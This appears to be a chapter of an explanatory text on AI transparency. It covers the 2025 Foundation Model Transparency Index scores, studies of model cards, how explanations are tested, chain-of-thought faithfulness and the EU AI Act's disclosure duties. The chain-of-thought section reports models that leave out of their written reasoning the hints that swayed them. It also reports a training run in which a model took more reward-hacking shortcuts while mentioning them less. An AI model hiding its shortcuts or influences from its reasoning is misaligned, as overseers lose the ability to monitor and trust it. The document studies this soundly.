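One indicator measures whether the company discloses the hardware used for the model's final training run. Under the scoring rule reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), the company must give the chip type and the number of chips, to one significant figure, for this particular model. It need not describe how the chips are connected.

| What a company might publish | Point? | Reason |
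|---|---|---|
| "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs" (the rule's own example) | Yes | Type and number |
| About 1,500 processors of three named types, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google (AI21 Labs, 2025) | Yes | Rough, but has both |
| 7.38 million hours of computing on H100 chips (Meta, 2025) | No | Type without number |
| "We train our models on H100 chips" (invented) | No | Nothing specific to this model |

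Meta's figure of 7.38 million chip-hours earns no credit because it doesn't give the number of chips. It could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 5,000 running for two. The year before, Meta had given the number of chips, 16,000 A100s. The hours are still informative, and they are more useful than the number of chips for estimating energy use. Each of the newer chips draws up to 700 watts, so the total comes to roughly 5 million kilowatt-hours at full power. A yes-or-no rule makes scoring consistent by ignoring such partial answers.

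### The 2025 results

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. In the table, "open weights" means that anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run the model themselves.

| Company | Score | Open weights | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Company |
| Writer | 72 | No | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | Index team |
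| Google | 41 | No | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | No | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | No | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | No | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | No | Index team |

The top three companies average 78 and the other ten just under 30, so the overall average overstates how open the typical company is.

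Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject areas, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on how people use the model after release, 26% on computing power and 29% on the model's impact. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, and ten companies disclosed nothing about the environmental effects of training. Scores were much higher for acceptable-use policies (69%) and for safeguards aimed at customers and outside developers (75%). Companies need these documents anyway to sell their products and limit their liability.

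Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap made the loan model's 79% too high, and headline test results from any of these companies may also be too high for this reason.

### Why the fall from 58 to 40 is not like for like

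The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Much of that rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the index team searched for information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The fall to 40 is just as hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. Fifty-five were new, and the team made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now it has to list those it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

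The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5, which pulls the overall figure down. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average drop was only five or six points, compared with 17 for the whole Index. Some of their individual scores changed much more. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

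Better evidence of a real loss comes from comparing one company's answers to the same question. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- In 2024 AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2025 it gave no figure.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and then stopped naming one.
- Amazon had promised to tell customers about new model versions and give them time to switch. It now publishes no such procedure for its newer models.

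No change in the scoring can explain these or Meta's missing chip count. Meta also released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship in 2025. Mistral's case is slightly different. It lost the point for open weights because it chose a closed model as its flagship, not because it withheld information about an open one.

Islam and Zaman apply the same 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about how developers built the base model, to 41 releases from 17 model families. This keeps changes in the questions from affecting the comparison. They searched for releases up to August 2026. Among 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

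Meta disclosed less about the training data of its later Llama models than about that of the first. For Llama 1, it listed seven data sources and the share of training data from each, such as 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Llama 2, it said only that the data was a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares again, but only for four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge.

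The sample is not representative, and older releases had more time to accumulate documentation. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the two researchers checked them one after the other, so the first researcher's judgments may have influenced the second's. They also carried an earlier disclosure forward only if the developer stated that it still applied. Some of the "losses" may therefore be cases in which nothing changed but the developer didn't say so. Readers can't identify these cases from the documentation, though the developer could clarify each one in a sentence.

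### Two studies of model documentation

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) first examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The cards had 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test results and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety testing, often superficially, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings.

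The researchers then built an automated scorer and ran it on 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. For each topic, the scorer searches the web for published documentation, and three language models rate what it finds, by majority vote, as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Topics carry different weights, and safety tests and serious risks such as cyberattacks account for 45% of the total.

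Documentation for the 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 of 200), hallucinations, meaning confident false statements (124), and child safety (116). Each topic was worth 4 points per model. Most developers scored below 60%, but xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%.

xAI's score of 80% in the Atlas is far higher than its 14 in the Index. The two teams assessed different models, and xAI had published a model card for the newer one, Grok 4.1, that focused on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in the Atlas. The Index allots 29 points to training data and computing power, and xAI got almost none of them. The Atlas's automated scorer may also be too generous. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, and the Index team found that its own agent often needed correcting.

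In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements for what a model card should contain, based on 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, as well as documentation templates and earlier studies. They compared these requirements with ten real model cards, five chosen at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and five from models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025.

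Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five popular ones covered 11. All ten described the quality of the data, training or test results. Only one reported an audit, and none covered explainability. Fairness was almost absent too, although the guidelines discuss it at length. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may treat model cards as marketing. But part of the gap comes from the template, because a developer who filled in every heading in the original 2019 proposal for model cards would cover only 20 of the 43 requirements.

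Ten cards are too few to give reliable percentages, and one researcher did most of the final coding. All ten cards also refer readers to other documents, so something missing from a card may be public elsewhere. Still, the two studies and the Index agree that developers generally document what a model can do more fully than what could go wrong with it.

### Open weights without open information

Transparency means having information about a model, which is different from being able to download it, though people often call downloadable models transparent. Suppose the bank downloads an open model to read applicants' payslips. It can run the model on its own computers, count the mistakes and adapt it without asking the developer for permission or information. But the weights are billions of numbers, and the bank can't tell from them which documents the developer trained the model on, whether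 the developer had the right to use them, or whether they included the bank's test payslips.

In the 2025 Index, companies with open flagship models are not consistently more transparent than those with closed ones. The five with open models average 50 and the eight with closed models average 35, but scores within the open group vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs average about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average about 30, which is lower than the closed group. Writer, which does not release its weights, came second overall.

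Islam and Zaman found a similar gap between kinds of open release. The 27 releases that offered little beyond weights met 5.19 of the 24 requirements on average, while the 14 that also included substantial training code and data resources met 16.07. Part of this gap is automatic, because releasing code and data both puts a model in the second group and meets some of the requirements. In the first group, 23 releases stated how much data the developer had used, but only one identified its main public datasets.

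Fully open models tend to come from research groups and public bodies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative, a body that defines open-source software, asks for. The same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. In Islam and Zaman's sample, all 14 of the more open releases, including the research models OLMo and Pythia, describe their data well enough for outsiders to obtain it. The findings on the sixteen and the 14 releases are compatible if the best-known open models come mostly from companies that don't describe their data this fully.

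Even a complete release may leave readers uninformed. The indicator requires releases to state the proportion of each language in the training data, but none of those 14 did. A researcher with the data could work it out, but a school deciding whether a model suits its Turkish-speaking pupils could not.

### What a score measures

To score high, a company must publish many specific statements in a form that the scorers accept, which takes effort as well as candour. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the Index team compiled. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

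The self-reporting companies also scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released code or terms of use. Reporting therefore doesn't explain the whole gap in total scores. These companies seem to be somewhat more open, but the two-to-one gap exaggerates the difference.

The total also gives unlike items equal weight. Publishing terms of use, which every company does, earns as much as publishing the results of risk tests. OpenAI and DeepSeek have similar totals, 35 and 32, but their results differ on 47 of the 100 indicators, and only ten of their points are for the same ones. OpenAI did much better on risks and safeguards, and DeepSeek on computing power and the design of the model. Someone worried about misuse would therefore rank OpenAI higher, while someone trying to reproduce the model would rank DeepSeek higher.

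Weighting the items, as the Atlas does, makes the priorities explicit, but they may still be wrong. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) derives its weights partly from how often 240 popular projects already report each item. This avoids arbitrary choices but risks giving low weight to items that nobody discloses.

Different questionnaires can also give the same model very different scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Google's Gemma 3 gets 74% on *MÖVE* in one of its sizes, but only 17% on Islam and Zaman's stricter list. Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, scores higher on both, with 90% on *MÖVE* for its larger version and 63% on Islam and Zaman's list. Two models may therefore rank in the same order on different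 questionnaires even when each model's score changes.

These scores don't show that a published statement is true. The loan model's card would earn a point for reporting an accuracy figure, even though the figure was wrong. The Index team also generally awards a point if a company explains that a contract forbids it to answer, or that it lacks the information and another named company has it. This is fair to the company, but it means a company can earn a point without the public getting the information.

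Companies can also learn what the scorers want. The team gave them sample answers in 2025, and almost all of IBM's answers follow their format. Some of IBM's lead may therefore come from careful form-filling, though this isn't evidence that its answers are wrong, and standard formats make comparison easier. Stanford's centre for foundation model research, which houses the Index, also has partnerships with IBM and Google. The Index states that these did not affect the scoring, and readers can check the published reports indicator by indicator.

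*Silent Updates* (2026), which scores model providers' public disclosures, treats a low score as a lack of publicly verifiable disclosure, not as evidence of misconduct. A company may have told a regulator or a customer under contract much more than it has told the public. The Index measures only whether information is publicly available.

Wan and colleagues still make a good case for scoring companies. "Transparency" is vague enough that any company can claim it, but readers can check whether a company has published the number of chips it used. Repeated scoring also reveals when companies stop disclosing something, as OpenAI did with its computing supplier. Scoring has also led some companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights from theft had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Eight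 of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index now disclose their measures, some of them because the Index team asked.

They also argue that the wide range of scores shows that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The argument is convincing for items such as data sources and model versions, which any developer could describe. It is weaker for computing power and cost. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, and a company spending far more to stay ahead of its rivals has more to lose by publishing its methods. But such a company could still tell customers how it handles new versions, and six of the 13 companies did not.

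## Explainability and how explanations are tested

None of the ten model cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined covered explainability. A developer might publish every fact about its model and still not explain to an applicant why the system rejected her.

Explainability means giving the reasons for an output in terms its audience understands, while interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model gets from input to output. A short formula is interpretable, but a neural network, which has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, usually isn't, though software may still produce an explanation of what it did. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) describe both building a model simple enough to follow and explaining a complex one afterwards. They complain that researchers use "interpretability"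 to mean several different things, and argue that a model's interpretability should be judged by how people behave when using it, not by its designer's intuition.

### How explainability relates to transparency

The IEEE drafters treat explainability as part of transparency. Winfield and colleagues define it as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to non-experts. Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* calls explainability "an important component of a transparent AI system" but assesses it as a separate principle. In that framework, explainability is for the people who use the system to make or carry out a decision, while transparency is for the people affected. At the bank, the loan officer would get the explanation and the applicant would get the disclosure.

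Two hypothetical systems show how this choice affects an assessment. In the first, the bank scores applicants with a three-term formula that any employee could work through in a minute, but keeps the formula secret. The model is interpretable and the reasons for its decisions are easy to state, but applicants aren't given them. Under AI Verify, this system could do well on explainability and badly on transparency. Under the IEEE definition, it does badly on both, because a secret formula isn't accessible to non-experts, however simple it is.

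In the second system, the bank uses a neural network and publishes everything: the code, the training data, the model's internal numbers, the test results and the logs. Still, nobody can say why the network refused a particular applicant. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it without understanding how the parts behave together, and they leave the question open.

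The answer again depends on the stakeholder. An auditor can get error rates by group from these files, but the applicant can't get a reason. If the bank admits that nobody can give her one, that doesn't replace the reason, but it is useful because she can then argue that the bank shouldn't use such a model for loans.

Explainability therefore concerns what someone can state about a system, while transparency concerns what information people receive. Separate findings on each are more useful to an assessor because the two banks need different fixes. The first could fix its problem immediately by publishing the formula, but the second may need a different model.

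AI Verify covers the second case. It acknowledges that explaining a particular output of a black-box model, one whose workings people can't follow, may be impossible, and in that case it relies on other measures such as accountability and clear communication. It also asks organisations to prefer models whose outputs are easier to explain, and to document the reasons, risks and trade-offs when they choose a less explainable one. Its examples of more explainable models include a decision tree, which a person can read as a short series of yes-or-no tests, and a foundation model with open weights. The decision tree is a sensible example, but the open-weight model is a strange one, since a person can't work out how it produces an output by reading a billion numbers.

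### An exact explanation and how it breaks down

Feature attribution is the most common way to explain a single output. It divides the output among the model's inputs, or "features", so that each gets a share of the credit or blame. Suppose the bank's secret formula is:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.3 × years employed

The bank measures each input in standard deviations from the average, a unit based on how much applicants typically differ. Someone who is average in every respect scores 0. One applicant's income is 1.0 standard deviation above average, their debt is 1.5 above and their years employed are 1.0 below.

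| Input | Her value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Debt | +1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Years employed | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | −1.0 |

This explanation is exact because the contributions add up to the score and each depends only on its own input. The applicant can also use it to plan. If the bank refuses everyone who scores below −0.5, she needs half a point more, which she could get by cutting her debt from 1.5 to 0.875 standard deviations above average.

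Even here the bank has to choose whom to compare her with. Her income counts in her favour against the average applicant, but it contributes −0.25 against a typical approved customer, whose income is 1.5 above average. Both results are correct, so a bank that left the comparison out of its letter could tell her either that her income helped or that it hurt, and she could not know why.

Complex models lose this exactness because their inputs interact. Suppose the bank adds a rule that subtracts another 0.4 if an applicant has both above-average debt and below-average years employed. Her score falls to −1.4. Neither debt nor employment alone caused the extra 0.4 drop, so any way of dividing it between them is a convention.

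A popular convention, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. To calculate it, one starts with an average applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to this applicant's values, and records how much the score changes at each step. Each input's changes are then averaged over every possible order. The score drops by the extra 0.4 once both debt and employment have been switched. Debt is switched second in half the orders and employment in the other half, so each gets −0.2. Her contributions become +0.5 for income, −1.4 for debt and −0.5 for employment.

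These attributions still add up to her score, but they no longer predict what would happen if she acted on them. If she brought her debt down to the average, the extra penalty would disappear and her score would rise by 1.6, to +0.2, rather than by the 1.4 that the attribution suggests. A real model may contain thousands of such interactions, and its output may also change nonlinearly or abruptly as a single input changes.

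The amount of computation is another problem. Three inputs give eight combinations of old and new values to try, and twenty give more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the contributions from a sample, and two runs can give slightly different answers. Some combinations also describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. The model still scores them, and those scores affect the explanation.

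### Testing an explanation against the model

The trial of the bank's refusal letter tested only whether applicants could name the main factor the letter gave. An assessor can check in several ways whether that factor was in fact the main one in the model's decision.

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Suppose the developer can't explain the loan model directly, so it fits a small decision tree to imitate the model's decisions and takes the reasons from the tree. An assessor runs both on 1,000 applications. They agree on 870, so the tree's fidelity is 87%. In the other 130 cases, the tree is a bad explanation of what the model did, even if it predicted repayment better.

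The average doesn't show how the 130 mismatches divide between approvals and refusals. If the tree matches 440 of the loan system's 480 approvals and 430 of its 520 refusals, then 90 refused applicants, or 17%, would get reasons from a tree that would have approved them. The bank writes explanations mainly for people it refuses, so the figure for refusals is the one to report. The assessor should also compare any fidelity score with that of a trivial rule, such as refusing everybody, which would score 85% for a lender that refused 85% of applicants.

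A decision tree can match a model's decisions without using the same inputs. If income and postcode are closely correlated, a tree that uses income can reproduce almost all the decisions of a model that uses postcode. To check which input the model relies on, the assessor changes one input while holding the others fixed. She takes the factor listed as most important in the letter explaining the decision, sets it to the average and runs the model again. If the score hardly changes, but changes a lot when she changes the postcode, the factor listed in the letter is wrong.

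A stability test checks whether the explanation stays the same when the input changes too little to matter. The assessor adds £20 to the applicant's income, which barely changes the score, and checks whether debt is still the main reason. If the letter now gives her short employment as the main reason, two nearly identical people could get contradictory advice. The assessor should also run the explanation software twice on the same application, because random sampling alone can change the order of the reasons.

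An explanation can be unstable because the system's decisions are. Small changes in income change many of the loan system's recommendations, and a faithful explanation has to change with them. The assessor should therefore count a changed explanation as a fault only when the score barely moved. She should also allow for near ties. If debt contributes −0.61 and employment −0.60, the letter should name both.

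The last technical test changes the model while keeping the applicant the same. If the assessor sets the weight on debt to zero in the formula above, debt's contribution should become zero too. For a neural network, she can scramble the internal numbers, which destroys whatever the network learned. If the explanation still cites debt, that reason must come from the application form or the explanation software, since the model no longer treats debt as it did. A letter with this error could get past every reader, because debt is a plausible reason for almost any refusal. A milder version of the test is useful whenever the bank updates the model. If version 2.1 gives employment more weight than version 2.0, some of the letters should change.

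An organisation can meet AI Verify's technical check on explainability without running any of these tests. The check sets no pass mark for the feature contributions and doesn't require them to match the model. The bank will have to choose its own thresholds, and 87% looks too low for refusal letters, because the people who get the wrong reasons may spend months paying off the wrong debt.

### Can people predict the system?

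An explanation can be faithful and still be useless to the person reading it. One way to test whether it is useful is to hide the model's output and ask people to predict it. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), this test, known as "simulability", is the more common way to measure interpretability.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people two versions of the task. In one, they had to work out a model's output for a given input. In the other, they saw the model's output and had to work out how a small change to the input would affect it. The models were of types that researchers usually call interpretable. Participants were less accurate when the model took more arithmetic operations to run. The bank's formula needs only five (three multiplications,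 an addition and a subtraction), but a decision tree with forty branches may be too hard for people to follow, even though decision trees are usually called interpretable.

The second task, predicting the effect of a change, is closer to what an applicant needs, because she wants to know what would happen if she paid off a credit card. It also requires some understanding of how the main factor works, whereas she can name that factor just by reading the letter. The task is easy to add to the trial of the refusal letter.

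### Can people spot its mistakes?

A loan officer needs to notice when a model's recommendation is wrong, not just predict what it will be. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can follow a model also catch its errors, in four experiments with 3,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. All participants saw the same apartments, and the researchers built the models so that their rounded predictions were the same on nearly all of them. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

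In the first experiment, 1,250 participants each practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following the model would have helped them, because it was on average more accurate than they were.

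The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 was on their screens.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, tested a possible cause by warning half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the error when they saw no warning, but there was no significant difference between the clear model and the black box when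 they did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it, and they acknowledge that they tested only one kind of model in one domain. The participants were members of the public recruited online, who had nothing to lose by making a mistake. An experienced loan officer might do better, or might do worse when tired from reviewing many files.

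These experiments predate today's language models, but they are still relevant to how an assessor should test an explanation. People shown the clear model were the best at predicting its output and the worst at detecting its errors, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. The experiments also suggest inexpensive changes to the bank's screen, which could flag unusual applications, ask the officer for his own view first, and show the weights only on request.

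### Do people rely on it only when it is right?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. An officer could avoid over-reliance by rejecting every recommendation, or under-reliance by accepting every one, without using any judgement. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly.

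*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

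| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Advice and the two separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| All of these, each verdict with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 67% |
| (Someone who always followed the advice) | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Averaged over both kinds of display, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. People made more correct decisions with explanations mostly because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right.

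That benefit depends on how often the AI's advice is correct. With the separate verdicts, people followed correct advice 4.9 percentage points more often but overrode wrong advice 6.1 points less often. If they behaved the same way with a less accurate system, the verdicts would do harm if less than about 55% of the advice was correct. A bank could run a successful trial on ordinary applications, then find that the same screen led to worse decisions in a recession not represented in the model's training data.

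Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of correct decisions, which invites confusion. Explanations increased that share, but they did not improve appropriate reliance as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines it, because people who merely comply with an accurate system are not discriminating between good and bad advice. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this when they break down the results, and they warn against reading the results as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. An assessor should ask for such a breakdown.

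The explanations in this study may have been especially persuasive because GPT-5.1 wrote each one to support its own verdict. Nobody tested whether the explanations matched how the model had reached its verdicts. But the result fits earlier research. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) which found that AI advice improved people's performance and that explanations added no further improvement. They also cite an exception, in which people relied less on wrong answers in particular when an explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

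*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance when people saw an AI's answers in a setting that did not focus on explanations. It examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers greatly improved their accuracy on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it had got wrong. The imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

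It may be better to show people evidence they can check than to give them an explanation they have to trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are only correlations, and the first was weak. Sceptical people may just be more likely to look for evidence. The bank could test the idea by showing some loan officers a paragraph of reasons and others the payslip next to the income on the form.

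Such a trial needs enough recommendations that the bank knows are wrong. If an officer reviews 40 old files and the system erred on four, the number of errors he catches will be mostly luck. The bank should add more files with wrong recommendations, tell officers only that some recommendations are wrong, and report separately how often they accept the correct ones and how often they reject the wrong ones.

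### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, though it seems like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and comes from the model itself. Suppose the bank has a language model read each application and draft a recommendation. If the reasoning read like a careful officer's notes, the bank would be tempted to file it as the reason for the decision.

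The model wrote the notes, but it may have reached its recommendation in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness, another term for fidelity, as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they look for behaviour that doesn't fit the written steps.

In the most common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it. They then check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is:

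influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Both models are now well out of date. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

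DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the graders applied different standards. Grading standards can change the results considerably. Young graded all the answers in two ways, and the second method began with a search for telltale words and gave 82.6% overall. For hints that a professor favoured an answer, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then presents the answer as the model's own work. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the hints and grading rule used.

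The kind of hint also made a difference. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. For the bank, the influences that models rarely acknowledge are the greater worry. A note on the file that another branch refused this applicant last year could sway a recommendation without appearing in the reasons. The bank can test this by adding such a note to a few hundred old applications and counting how many recommendations change, and how many of the changed recommendations mention the note.

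Openness didn't guarantee faithful reasoning. The larger of the two fully open OLMo models in the test scored 81.0%, and the smaller scored 56.9%. So even with complete documentation, a reader of the smaller model's reasoning would often miss what had changed its answer.

The reader may not see the reasoning at all. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint in some way, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. If the bank shows applicants only the final answer, it may leave out a reason recorded in its own logs.

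*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, which are artificial and might make a model's reasoning less faithful than it is in ordinary use. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically opposite questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but not perfectly.

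Unfaithful reasoning can still be valuable evidence. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it is an incomplete account of the model's computation. If the bank's model writes that it marked an applicant down for her surname, the bank should investigate, whatever else the text omits. The bank learns much less if the reasoning never mentions surnames, so it should then change the surnames on some applications and check whether the recommendations change.

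Training can make that silence even less informative. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

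The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while shortcut-related features became 26% more frequent in its solutions. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

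If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would have been 126 by the end. The model's reasoning would have mentioned about 89 of the original 100, but only about 80 of the 126. Someone who monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would therefore have seen a modest improvement even though shortcuts had increased, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a much larger one.

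This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models, but the mechanism is simple. A penalty on what a model writes rewards it for writing something else, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to stop mentioning the shortcut. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A bank that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should ask its supplier whether training rewarded or punished that text, because a model card that reports only how often the reasoning mentions a shortcut would have made this run look like a success.

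## What the law requires developers to show

A supplier can often refuse to share its test logs or explain how it trained a model, and a small customer may have no way to insist. Legislation makes some disclosures compulsory. The EU's AI Act, which covers more kinds of system than most such laws, sets separate transparency duties toward different recipients, and these duties start on different dates.

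The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these, like the loan system, are stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as surgical robots.

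### Five duties and their dates

| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Authorities and independent assessors | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Event logs (Article 12) | Whoever monitors or investigates the system | The same two dates |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployers | The same two dates |
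| Notices and marking (Article 50) | The public | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | The EU's AI Office, developers who build on the model, and the public | 2 August 2025 |

The EU set the current compliance dates for high-risk AI systems in July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). Stand-alone systems had been due to comply on 2 August 2026 and regulated products a year later. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU delayed these dates mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies not to wait, because the duties haven't changed and take considerable time to prepare for.

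Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after those dates. If a developer first sells a loan system in November 2027, the duties won't apply until the developer significantly changes the design. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so the developer could keep selling new copies to other banks. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives developers a reason to release early and then leave the design alone. Credit models need regular updates, so banks will need to know whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant change.

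### The file, the logs and the instructions

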